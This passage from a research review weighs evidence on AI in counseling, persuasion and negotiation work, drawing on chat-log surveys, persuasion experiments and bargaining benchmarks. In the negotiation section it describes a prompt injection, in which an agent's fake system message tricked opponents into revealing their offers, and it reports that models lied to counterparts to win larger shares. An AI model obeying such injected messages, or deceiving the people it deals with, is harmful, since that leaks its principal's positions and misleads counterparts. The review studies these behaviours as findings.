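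Almost none of this is recorded as counseling work. The person typing is in the client's position, and there is no counselor whose task it could be. O*NET describes paid occupations, and Tomlinson and colleagues note that it leaves out valuable work done at home or by volunteers. Observed exposure counts only work-related use. Bick and colleagues found that 55% of adults used generative AI outside work in May 2026, but linked only job use to tasks.

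Microsoft's score is a partial exception because it is based on what the AI does in any conversation, whether or not the user is at work. A chat in which Copilot advises someone about a divorce could therefore raise the score for counselors. This rule is more sensible for measuring what AI can do, since a client's conversation with a chatbot is better evidence of whether AI can counsel than a counselor's request to tidy up notes.

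The 48 million messages show that people want to use chatbots and are willing to, but only trials can show whether chatbots bring relief. People may use a chatbot because they find it helpful, or just because it is free and available at night.

### When low use means low capability

Bick and colleagues' model of adoption helps with reading a low number. Worker i uses AI for task t if

gₜ > μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

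Here gₜ is the gain in productivity and μₜ is a barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a ban on sharing client data. The term ξᵢ is the worker's own reluctance or lack of practice, and εᵢₜ covers anything else that makes a task harder for a particular worker to adapt. Low use is evidence of low capability only if the terms on the right are small.

**Law.** Anthropic lists representing clients in court among the tasks beyond AI's reach. But courts decide who may appear before them, so a chatbot's absence from court is weak evidence about how well it can argue a case. Richmond gives the example of court reporters, who have some of the highest exposure scores, although the law in most jurisdictions requires a person to certify each transcript. The logs also contain no sign of Claude authorising drug refills, a task the 2023 raters considered fully exposed.

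Bick and colleagues suspect that liability and confidentiality explain the low rates of AI use for prescribing treatments and evaluating patients, but the survey didn't ask people why they avoid AI. Comparing clinics that have an approved tool with clinics that forbid such tools would help test this explanation.

The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, and the task and the individual worker together explain 44%. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. A low rate of AI use for caring tasks may therefore partly reflect that the people who do them have had less practice with AI in the rest of their work.

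A product's design also affects who uses it. Someone who negotiates by phone can't bring a text chatbot into the call, however well it bargains. Customer service is the clearest example. In the survey, 30% of representatives used AI, yet the occupation has nearly the highest observed exposure in Anthropic's data. Both figures can be right if companies are building systems that answer customers directly and most representatives never use them.

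Richmond writes that AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of an online customer service representative, but that many customers prefer a person. The framework's "relational" category covers jobs whose value depends on trust, care or persuasion, but Richmond assigns it only to occupations that don't already need a person for physical or legal reasons. A licensed counselor could count as protected by law even if clients keep coming because of trust. The category therefore understates how many jobs depend on people's preferences.

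Failed attempts are better evidence about capability than low use is. Copilot users often asked for images and data analysis in 2024, and Copilot did badly at both, which is good evidence about that system in that year. Researchers could use Bick and colleagues' data to check whether workers who use AI for most of their other tasks, in workplaces that allow it, still avoid it when they counsel or negotiate. If they did, lack of capability would be a likelier explanation, at least for the products they had.

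## Experiments on persuasion

Unlike chat logs, experiments can record whether the other person changed their mind, bought the recommended product or gave money. In recent experiments, AI systems have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but only in a chat window and with paid participants.

### Measuring persuasion

Most experimenters measure attitudes. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, for example from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. A control group talks about something else, because ratings can drift even when nobody is trying to change them. The persuasive effect is

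E = (change in the persuaded group) − (change in the control group)

If average agreement rises from 40 to 53 among people who argued with a chatbot and from 40 to 41 in the control group, E is 13 − 1 = 12 points. In practice, researchers estimate E with a regression that also adjusts for factors such as the topic.

Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, so some experimenters put money at stake. They may pay participants for correct answers or good investments, so that following bad advice reduces their earnings. Or they may give participants a bonus and let them donate part of it to charity. The sums are small and come from the researchers, but a donation is much closer than a rating to what a fundraiser's employer wants.

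### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 295 human persuaders in four experiments. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited on Prolific and paid about £12 an hour. A November revision of the June 2026 paper added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by giving information, the strategy earlier work had found most effective.

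| Experiment | Human persuaders | Outcome | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laypeople, tournament winners and elite debaters | Attitude, 0–100 | 6.0 points over the debaters |
| 2 | Elite debaters after coaching | Attitude, 0–100 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | Professional canvassers | Attitude, 0–100 | 5.9 points |
| 4 | Professional canvassers | Share of a £1 bonus donated | 14.7 points |

The first experiment tested AI against much stronger persuaders than the unpaid volunteers in many earlier tests. They included the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half with real participants, and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI still beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation between individual persuaders within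 each group was only about 0.7 points, which would leave even the best of them well short of AI.

In the second experiment, 43 debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI still led, but by less than in the first experiment.

What did remove it was slowing the AI down. Left alone, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore held one group of AI persuaders to about 51 words and 92 seconds. The models kept missing the word limit, so the researchers reset it every day:

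new target = (51 − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the sample collected so far and M is the model's average length to date. If a model averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words. With these limits, the AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

The third experiment tested 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues paid them £140 an hour and told them the issues a week in advance. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

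### Money for Save the Children

A canvasser's job is to raise donations, and attitudes are only a proxy for that. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations to Save the Children, a cause the canvassers knew well because their firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with one of 18 canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to focus on concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

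Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. Claude persuaded more people to donate (by 6.0 percentage points), and the donors also gave more.

The AI's effect was therefore 3.2 times the canvassers'. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point lead, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points. At the upper end, the AI would have been less than twice as effective. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium and seeking unusually small gifts. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36.50 of their own money.

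Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants from the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The fading hardly matters for a single appeal, since the charity already has the money, but it matters much more to a campaign that needs votes in the autumn or a charity that depends on monthly donations.

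### Quizzes and index funds

Persuaders sometimes have to argue for something false or bad for the listener, and two experiments tested this with money at stake.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. For most of them, a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued by chat for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the assigned answer.

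Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Someone who ignored the persuader would have chosen the assigned answer on about half the questions, so Claude raised the rate by about 17.5 points and the humans by about 10. The difference was largest when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of questions right, compared with 55.1% for those Claude was misleading.

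Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders were as effective at the end of the quiz as at the start. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument in the same way made almost no difference.

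Liu and colleagues later tested DeepSeek v3 and found that it was not significantly better than the humans overall. They had no new human group, so they compared it with the people from the first experiment.

In the second experiment, the listener had real difficulty working out which option was better. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, the other 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end. Since both funds rise and fall together, the better one is simply the one with the larger value of

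(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

where x is the amount the investor puts in each period. With x = 40, the first fund gives 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 and the second 34 × 0.97 = 33.0. With x = 100, the second wins by 91.2 to 89.2. Each investor had already fixed x, so one fund was certain to pay more than the other whatever the index did. Without advice, 63.7% chose it.

The advisers were a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, lay participants paid on commission, and 200 Prolific users who said they worked as financial advisers. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote.

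| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The last column measures how far the adviser could steer the choice. Professional advisers closed more than half of the gap between lay advisers and the chatbots. The remaining gap is uncertain because the professional group was small. It would be risky to conclude from the lay results alone that a bank's chatbot sells more than its staff.

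Investors knew they were talking to an AI adviser. In the bank version, they also knew that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but this knowledge made no detectable difference. Financial skill gave limited protection. Among investors who had put in enough for the second fund to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 47.9% did so when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund. A real bank that used AI this way would risk trouble with its regulator, so the first column is the better guide to deployable capability.

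### An average of zero

These results clash with Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, who pooled 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. To combine different scales, they expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g = c × (AI average − human average) / standard deviation

where c is a small correction for sample size. The average g was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so they found no significant difference between AI and people.

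The results conflict even in the same units. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure), the debaters' 6-point deficit would be a g of 0.24, well outside that interval. But the interval is for the average of the 12 comparisons, whose results varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. A new experiment can find an effect far from 0.02 without contradicting the average, so the useful question is why the results differ.

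Weaker human persuaders cannot explain why the newer results are better for AI, because the later experiments mostly used stronger ones and AI still won. Hölbling and colleagues did not test this explanation. Within single experiments, AI's lead is smaller against better humans, such as the professional advisers, so earlier wins over laypeople exaggerate what an employer would gain from using AI.

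**Model age.** The pooled studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Hackenburg and colleagues used mostly newer ones, of which Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Newer models probably account for some of the change. But Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between model families when they analyzed model family alone, and in their combined analysis the GPT-3 family outperformed GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The newer experiments also used a better prompt, so we can't tell from them how much the model itself contributed.

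**Message format.** In seven of the 12 comparisons people read one fixed text, and the other five involved a conversation. Analysed on its own, format made little difference (0.05 in favour of conversation, not significant). Analysed together with model and topic, it made a difference of 0.49, which would easily explain the conflicting results. However, the combined analysis fitted six numbers to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. The quiz experiment, one of the pooled studies, suggests that it is, because the coefficients for that experiment add up to about −0.07 (0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236), a narrow human win, whereas Claude won.

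Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, interprets the meta-analysis as showing that model, format and topic caused most of the variation. Twelve comparisons are too few to support that conclusion, but other experiments strengthen the case for format. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, limited AI and human writers to a single 280-character post appealing for donations to cancer charities. Participants gave an average of 14.2% of their ten-cent bonuses in response to GPT-4.5's posts, against 12.7% for posts by writers with training in behavioural science. In the comparison with paid lay writers, the figures were 13.3% for GPT-4.5 and 10.5% for the writers. So AI still outperforms people when each has one short message, but narrowly. Hackenburg and colleagues' randomised test of limits on length and speed points the same way.

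A long conversation isn't always enough to give AI a lead, either. In the largest pooled study, which contributed nearly half of the participants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed politics over several turns, and the combined analysis puts its expected lead at about zero. Another pooled study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that when GPT-4 also had personal data about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Format is the best-supported of the three explanations, and it probably works together with newer models and better prompts.

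### Where the advantage comes from

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it can deliver more information in the time available. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was no longer significant.

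Because the researchers assigned the limits on length and speed at random, we can conclude that the limits reduced persuasion. They didn't vary the number of claims separately, so the number of claims may only be correlated with something else in long, quick messages that persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that extra claims might each add to the persuasion, raise the chance of hitting on the right argument, or just make a case look strong.

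Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of its claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Employers have a practical reason to care about the difference, since a charity or lender can get into trouble for false claims even when those claims persuade people.

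The volume of information explains less in other settings. In the fund experiment, the chatbot's replies were longer than the human advisers', but length and five other measures of language didn't account for its lead. That may be because only two fees mattered and there was little else to say. Greubel and colleagues explained more of the lead with a persuasiveness score, which cut the gap from 12.2 points to 2.2. But the model that produced the scores, GPT-5 mini, had also written the chatbot's advice and may have rated its own style more highly.

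Liu and colleagues suggest that confident language matters. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and their use correlated with higher compliance. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this and found that AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders but was still more persuasive. In the quiz, Claude also wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, so the result loosely fits the volume explanation too.

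Few of these accounts involve understanding the listener, which persuasion is usually thought to require. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) tested that ability directly. A persuader had to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals. The target knew only some facts about the proposals and cared about some effects more than others. Telling the target everything would lead it to the wrong proposal, so the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted, then reveal the right two facts.

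In the first experiment, the target was a program that followed its assigned preferences exactly and never volunteered information. In the other two, the target was a person who either played an assigned role or acted on their own views. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in some cases but not others.

| Target | OpenAI's o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, visible | People, visible |
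|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person in an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to work out the hidden facts for itself, it did no better than chance (about 10%) against the program. With people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues' transcripts suggest why. The model asked human targets few questions and gave them a lot of information. People often mentioned what they wanted without being asked, and they didn't penalize irrelevant facts as the program did.

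The groups with human targets were small (18 to 62 games each) because the researchers dropped many games in which the target's first choice didn't match their preferences. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions. The result still counts against the old idea that a machine must read people well before it can persuade them, which was part of Frey and Osborne's social bottleneck. It also suggests that AI may struggle with guarded customers, who are more like the programmed target than like a talkative volunteer.

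### From paid chats to paid jobs

The work that most closely matches these experiments is written conversation with someone who has already agreed to talk, such as an online shop's sales chat or a charity's replies to people who are thinking of giving. There is strong evidence that AI can do this work as well as a competent worker, at least for small decisions. Even if the AI's speed makes the comparison with humans unequal, it is a real advantage for an employer, who wouldn't slow the system down to human speed.

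At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word message takes about two minutes to say, and few people would listen to that on the phone. A voice system would have to be briefer, which would probably reduce its lead. Losing the lead would not rule out using such a system, as long as it still matched a competent worker. None of these experiments used voice, so paid deployments by phone are better evidence on whether it would. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of studies with more than 80,000 participants, limits its claim that AI beats experts to "short text conversations".

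Fundraisers and campaigners also have to get people to talk to them in the first place. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The effect per person approached is

reach × E

where reach is the share of people who agree to talk. With a reach of 73/8,000 and the 12.8-point effect that AI had in the canvassers' experiment, attitudes would move by about 0.12 points per person approached. A canvasser with an effect of 6.9 points would match this by getting not quite twice as many people to talk. Experienced canvassers might well manage that, since stopping strangers is a large part of their job, but nobody measured it here. On the other hand, software can approach far more people for the same money, at least until they learn to ignore it.

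Repeated contact probably favours people, though the evidence is thin. Claude became less persuasive over the quiz mainly when it misled the quiz taker. When it argued for the right answer, the decline was too small to be statistically significant, so an honest AI adviser might keep its customers' trust. But the quiz was only ten questions in one sitting, far less contact than managing a client's account for years, and all the persuaders were strangers to the quiz takers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends or doctors can be unusually persuasive because the listener already knows them, and that experienced salespeople might do better than the humans they tested.

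Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet beat professionals outside the lab. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships, which these experiments left out by design. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that AI does not persuade people outside the lab, because an organisation that sways people with AI has little reason to advertise it, and the AI's effect would be hard to separate from that of everything else its audience saw.

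The experiments least resemble jobs in which the other person has something to lose by agreeing. Participants risked at most the few pounds they could earn, and most lost nothing by changing their minds. A debtor who agrees to pay gives up money that may be needed for rent, and so has a strong reason to hang up. Debtors can also respond to a good argument by offering to pay half, and then the collector has to bargain.

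## Experiments and simulations of negotiation

A debt collector offered half the money can accept, hold out or suggest other terms, such as full payment over a longer period. Negotiation experiments score the results of choices like these. In written bargaining over a price, a strong model has beaten trained business students. But most of the evidence comes from AI systems bargaining with each other, and almost none covers parties who will deal with each other again.

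### What the tests score

Most tests start from what each side would get if the talks failed, which negotiators call its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of tests adapted from business school exercises, define a side's surplus as the deal's value to that side minus the value of its BATNA:

s₁ = u₁ − b₁

If the two sides gain s₁ and s₂ from a deal, the total gain is P = s₁ + s₂ and the first side's share is s₁ / P. A negotiator *claims* value by raising their own share and *creates* value by raising P. Researchers also record how often the two sides reach a deal, and some ask how satisfied the other side was.

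Suppose a purchasing agent and a supplier have to settle the price and delivery date for a batch of parts. The parts are worth $100,000 to the buyer if they arrive in a month and $130,000 if they arrive in a week. The supplier's costs are $60,000 for delivery in a month and $70,000 for delivery in a week. Neither side has another offer, so each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) is worth zero.

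| Deal | Buyer's surplus | Supplier's surplus | Total pie | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000, in a month | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | 75% |
| $98,000, in a week | $32,000 | $28,000 | $60,000 | 53% |
| $110,000, in a week | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | 33% |

The $70,000 deal gives the buyer the largest share of the gains, but both sides are better off with the $98,000 deal, which includes fast delivery. A buyer who pays $110,000 for fast delivery would have done better to bargain hard for slow delivery. The buyer has to reveal that it is in a hurry to get fast delivery, and the supplier can use that to raise the price.

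Even the deal rate can be misleading, because a test that only counted deals would record a success if the supplier agreed to deliver in a month for $55,000 and lost $5,000.

### AI against AI

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes the largest test, a competition led by MIT researchers in February 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for an AI negotiator, and every entry bargained against every other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a final count of 182,812 negotiations, with instructions from 286 people. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so only the instructions differed. They bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The organisers scored value claimed, value created, the other side's impression and the number of turns.

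GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100. In the 2025 version of the paper, which covers about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues report that warm agents earned more points in the rental and job negotiations because they reached more deals. They earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents earned more points per deal but created less value.

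These findings are consistent because an agent's average gain is its deal rate multiplied by its gain per deal. With invented numbers, a ruthless agent that gains $35 in half of its negotiations averages $17.50, and a warm one that gains $25 in 80% of them averages $20. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an entry with instructions to win by ruthless tactics. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and use what it learned to get the best terms. It did well on every measure except perhaps speed, which the article doesn't mention.

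Warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and can't realistically walk away. A small supplier with one large customer is in that position.

The competition also showed that AI negotiators can be tricked into revealing their offers, a weakness human negotiators mostly don't share. An entry called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a fake system message asking them to list their offers from opening to final, and many complied. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent, though its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4%. Good bargaining can't protect a company if its purchasing software reveals the highest price it will pay when asked.

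No human negotiators did the same tasks for comparison, so the results show which instructions work best, not whether AI could replace a negotiator. Liang and Xu instead compared AI negotiators' results with the outcome that game theory predicts for perfectly rational players. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect.

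The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory. If each round of delay reduces the surplus, the extra rounds waste 21 to 34% of the possible surplus. However, Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test, and a few more rounds between two programs may take only seconds.

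The deal rate was high, but some of the deals were bad. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the best. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps that a company would normally add, and an automatic profit check would catch most loss-making contracts.

A model's strength was a poor predictor of who got the larger share. When both sides used the same model, the buyer took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Each agent's patience setting, which a purchasing manager could change in a sentence, mattered more and accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced.

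Patience can win more of the surplus but lead to fewer deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% of the available surplus as a seller but had the lowest deal rate of the frontier models in that role, at 91.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and kept only 24.3% of the surplus.

Conversation seems to have mattered less than one might expect of an interpersonal skill. In one experiment in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), researchers removed the other side's written messages and left only its offers. The ranking of the three models didn't change, and all three captured more surplus. Liang and Xu found that banning messages did shift the split between buyers and sellers, but in opposite directions for different companies' models. In both cases, agents could bargain over a few numbers with little or no conversation. That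 is weak evidence about the work of a mediator whose clients refuse to be in the same room.

### Agents that buy and sell for their users

When an agent spends someone else's money, following instructions matters as much as bargaining well. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers and sellers haggled over real consumer products, and weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with evenly matched ones. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent got a discount on the usual $1,000 price but then agreed to pay $900. A spending cap in the payment system would have stopped that purchase, but limits on warranties or delivery terms are harder to write.

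The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had a $100 budget and a week to trade on the company's Slack without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel for research. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. People hardly noticed, and they gave deals by the two models almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their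 Haiku results.

This is a problem for any test that relies on client satisfaction, because clients can be satisfied with an agent that bargains badly. The same is presumably true of human agents.

Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given Claude. This seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where instructions determined the results, and with *Agentic Interactions*, where results varied systematically with who wrote the agents' instructions. But the MIT entrants all used one model, so only their instructions could make a difference, and they had time to test and revise them. Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. The results are compatible if detailed preparation and specific numbers help and a request to be tough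 does not.

*Project Deal* shows that current agents can find a trading partner, agree on a price and commit their users to it. It had no comparison group of employees haggling for themselves, and its participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake that reflected missing information more than poor bargaining.

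### AI against people

*PieArena* has the best human baseline of these tests. Zhu and colleagues recruited students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite US business school, citing earlier research finding that such students negotiate about as well as professionals. The students bargained with GPT-5 by text for up to six rounds.

In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the bargaining surplus and students took 39.7% across the 68 sessions analysed. The two sides reached a deal in 92.1% of all sessions. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its lead could come from that role.

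Negotiating a job offer with several terms was a harder test for the AI. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round. The students took 53.8% of the value being negotiated, but the analysis included only 40 sessions, so their lead could easily be due to chance. GPT-5, which is no longer among the strongest models, therefore roughly equalled well-prepared people.

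Zhu and colleagues also compared how much value pairs of students and pairs of identical models created. The students reached 87.4% of the maximum joint value and GPT-5 reached 96.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0% without the planning software and 90.3% with it. An exposure rater who considers only the model itself could therefore underestimate what an employer could build with it.

Some of the models' success came from lying, which an employer might not accept. When models bargained with each other, an AI judge put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. Lying was often more common when price was the only thing being negotiated, probably because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. A purchasing agent who invents a rival quote can damage the firm's reputation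 and perhaps expose it to a lawsuit.

Nearly all of the 13 models in the final set respected their BATNA almost every time, but this overstates how reliably AI models in general do so. Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and screened out those that couldn't reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed.

People can also push models into accepting bad terms. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite a 2024 study in which people easily exploited AI negotiators through manipulative prompts and persistence, as well as evidence that models concede where a person would hold out. Liang and Xu describe a more recent experiment by Chen and Huang in which AI suppliers bargained with human retailers much as human suppliers do, but needed to be told their minimum profit to behave consistently, which a firm can easily do if it knows the figure.

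The evidence that models concede too readily comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three, where players valued colored chips differently and kept their valuations private. Groups of AI agents then played games with the same starting chips. In the medium version of the game, human groups achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and AI groups achieved up to 62%.

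People and AI agents reached similar totals in different ways. The AI agents made generous offers that other AI agents usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fair but were refused more often. No group mixed people and AI, and a generous agent might do much worse against a stubborn person. A program written specifically for the game beat both, with 74 to 80%. The AI models date from 2024, so the comparison with people is out of date, but tests in which AI agents negotiate only with each other still may not show how they would do against people.

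Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, call the evidence mixed on whether people treat an AI opponent as they would a person. They list *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) among the studies that point to important differences. In that laboratory experiment, participants bargained live with a person or a GPT agent.

### AI that advises, coaches or mediates

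An employer may want AI to help a negotiator instead of replacing one. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of help with 243 people, who played the same chip game in groups of three. An advisor suggested each move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate took the turn for the player. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore them. Each group played once with each kind.

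| Kind of help | Change in the group's gain, as a share of the maximum | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

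Zhu and colleagues think the advisor failed because players changed or ignored its suggestions. Consistent with this, accepted offers that came from the advisor produced more joint gain (3.20) than players' own (2.68), although players may have turned to the advisor in easier situations. Time pressure probably contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took about ten of them. A labor relations specialist who prepares for weeks would have time to consider the advice. The result is therefore weak evidence against using AI to prepare for negotiations, but it suggests that keeping a person in charge can reduce the benefit of AI advice.

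Yang and Nyarko gave AI a neutral role, closer to a mediator's. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by text. In half of the experiment, after a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted. Once the price is fixed, a buyer can admit to being in a hurry without having to pay more, which removes the difficulty in the parts supplier example.

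Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The new deal kept the same price in 73 of the 75 pairs, and the AI mostly added terms that people had left out, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Average satisfaction was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for pairs without the AI. Earlier negotiation software did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, partly because the pairs had to reopen talks themselves.

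The pairs without the AI had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed. The experiment also didn't measure whether the added terms were worth anything. Most importantly, these pairs had already reached a deal, whereas people usually hire a mediator because they can't reach one. Yang and Nyarko mention a system tested closer to that situation, the Habermas Machine. It collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted group statements, which participants preferred to a human mediator's.

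### What purchasing agents, mediators and labor relations specialists face

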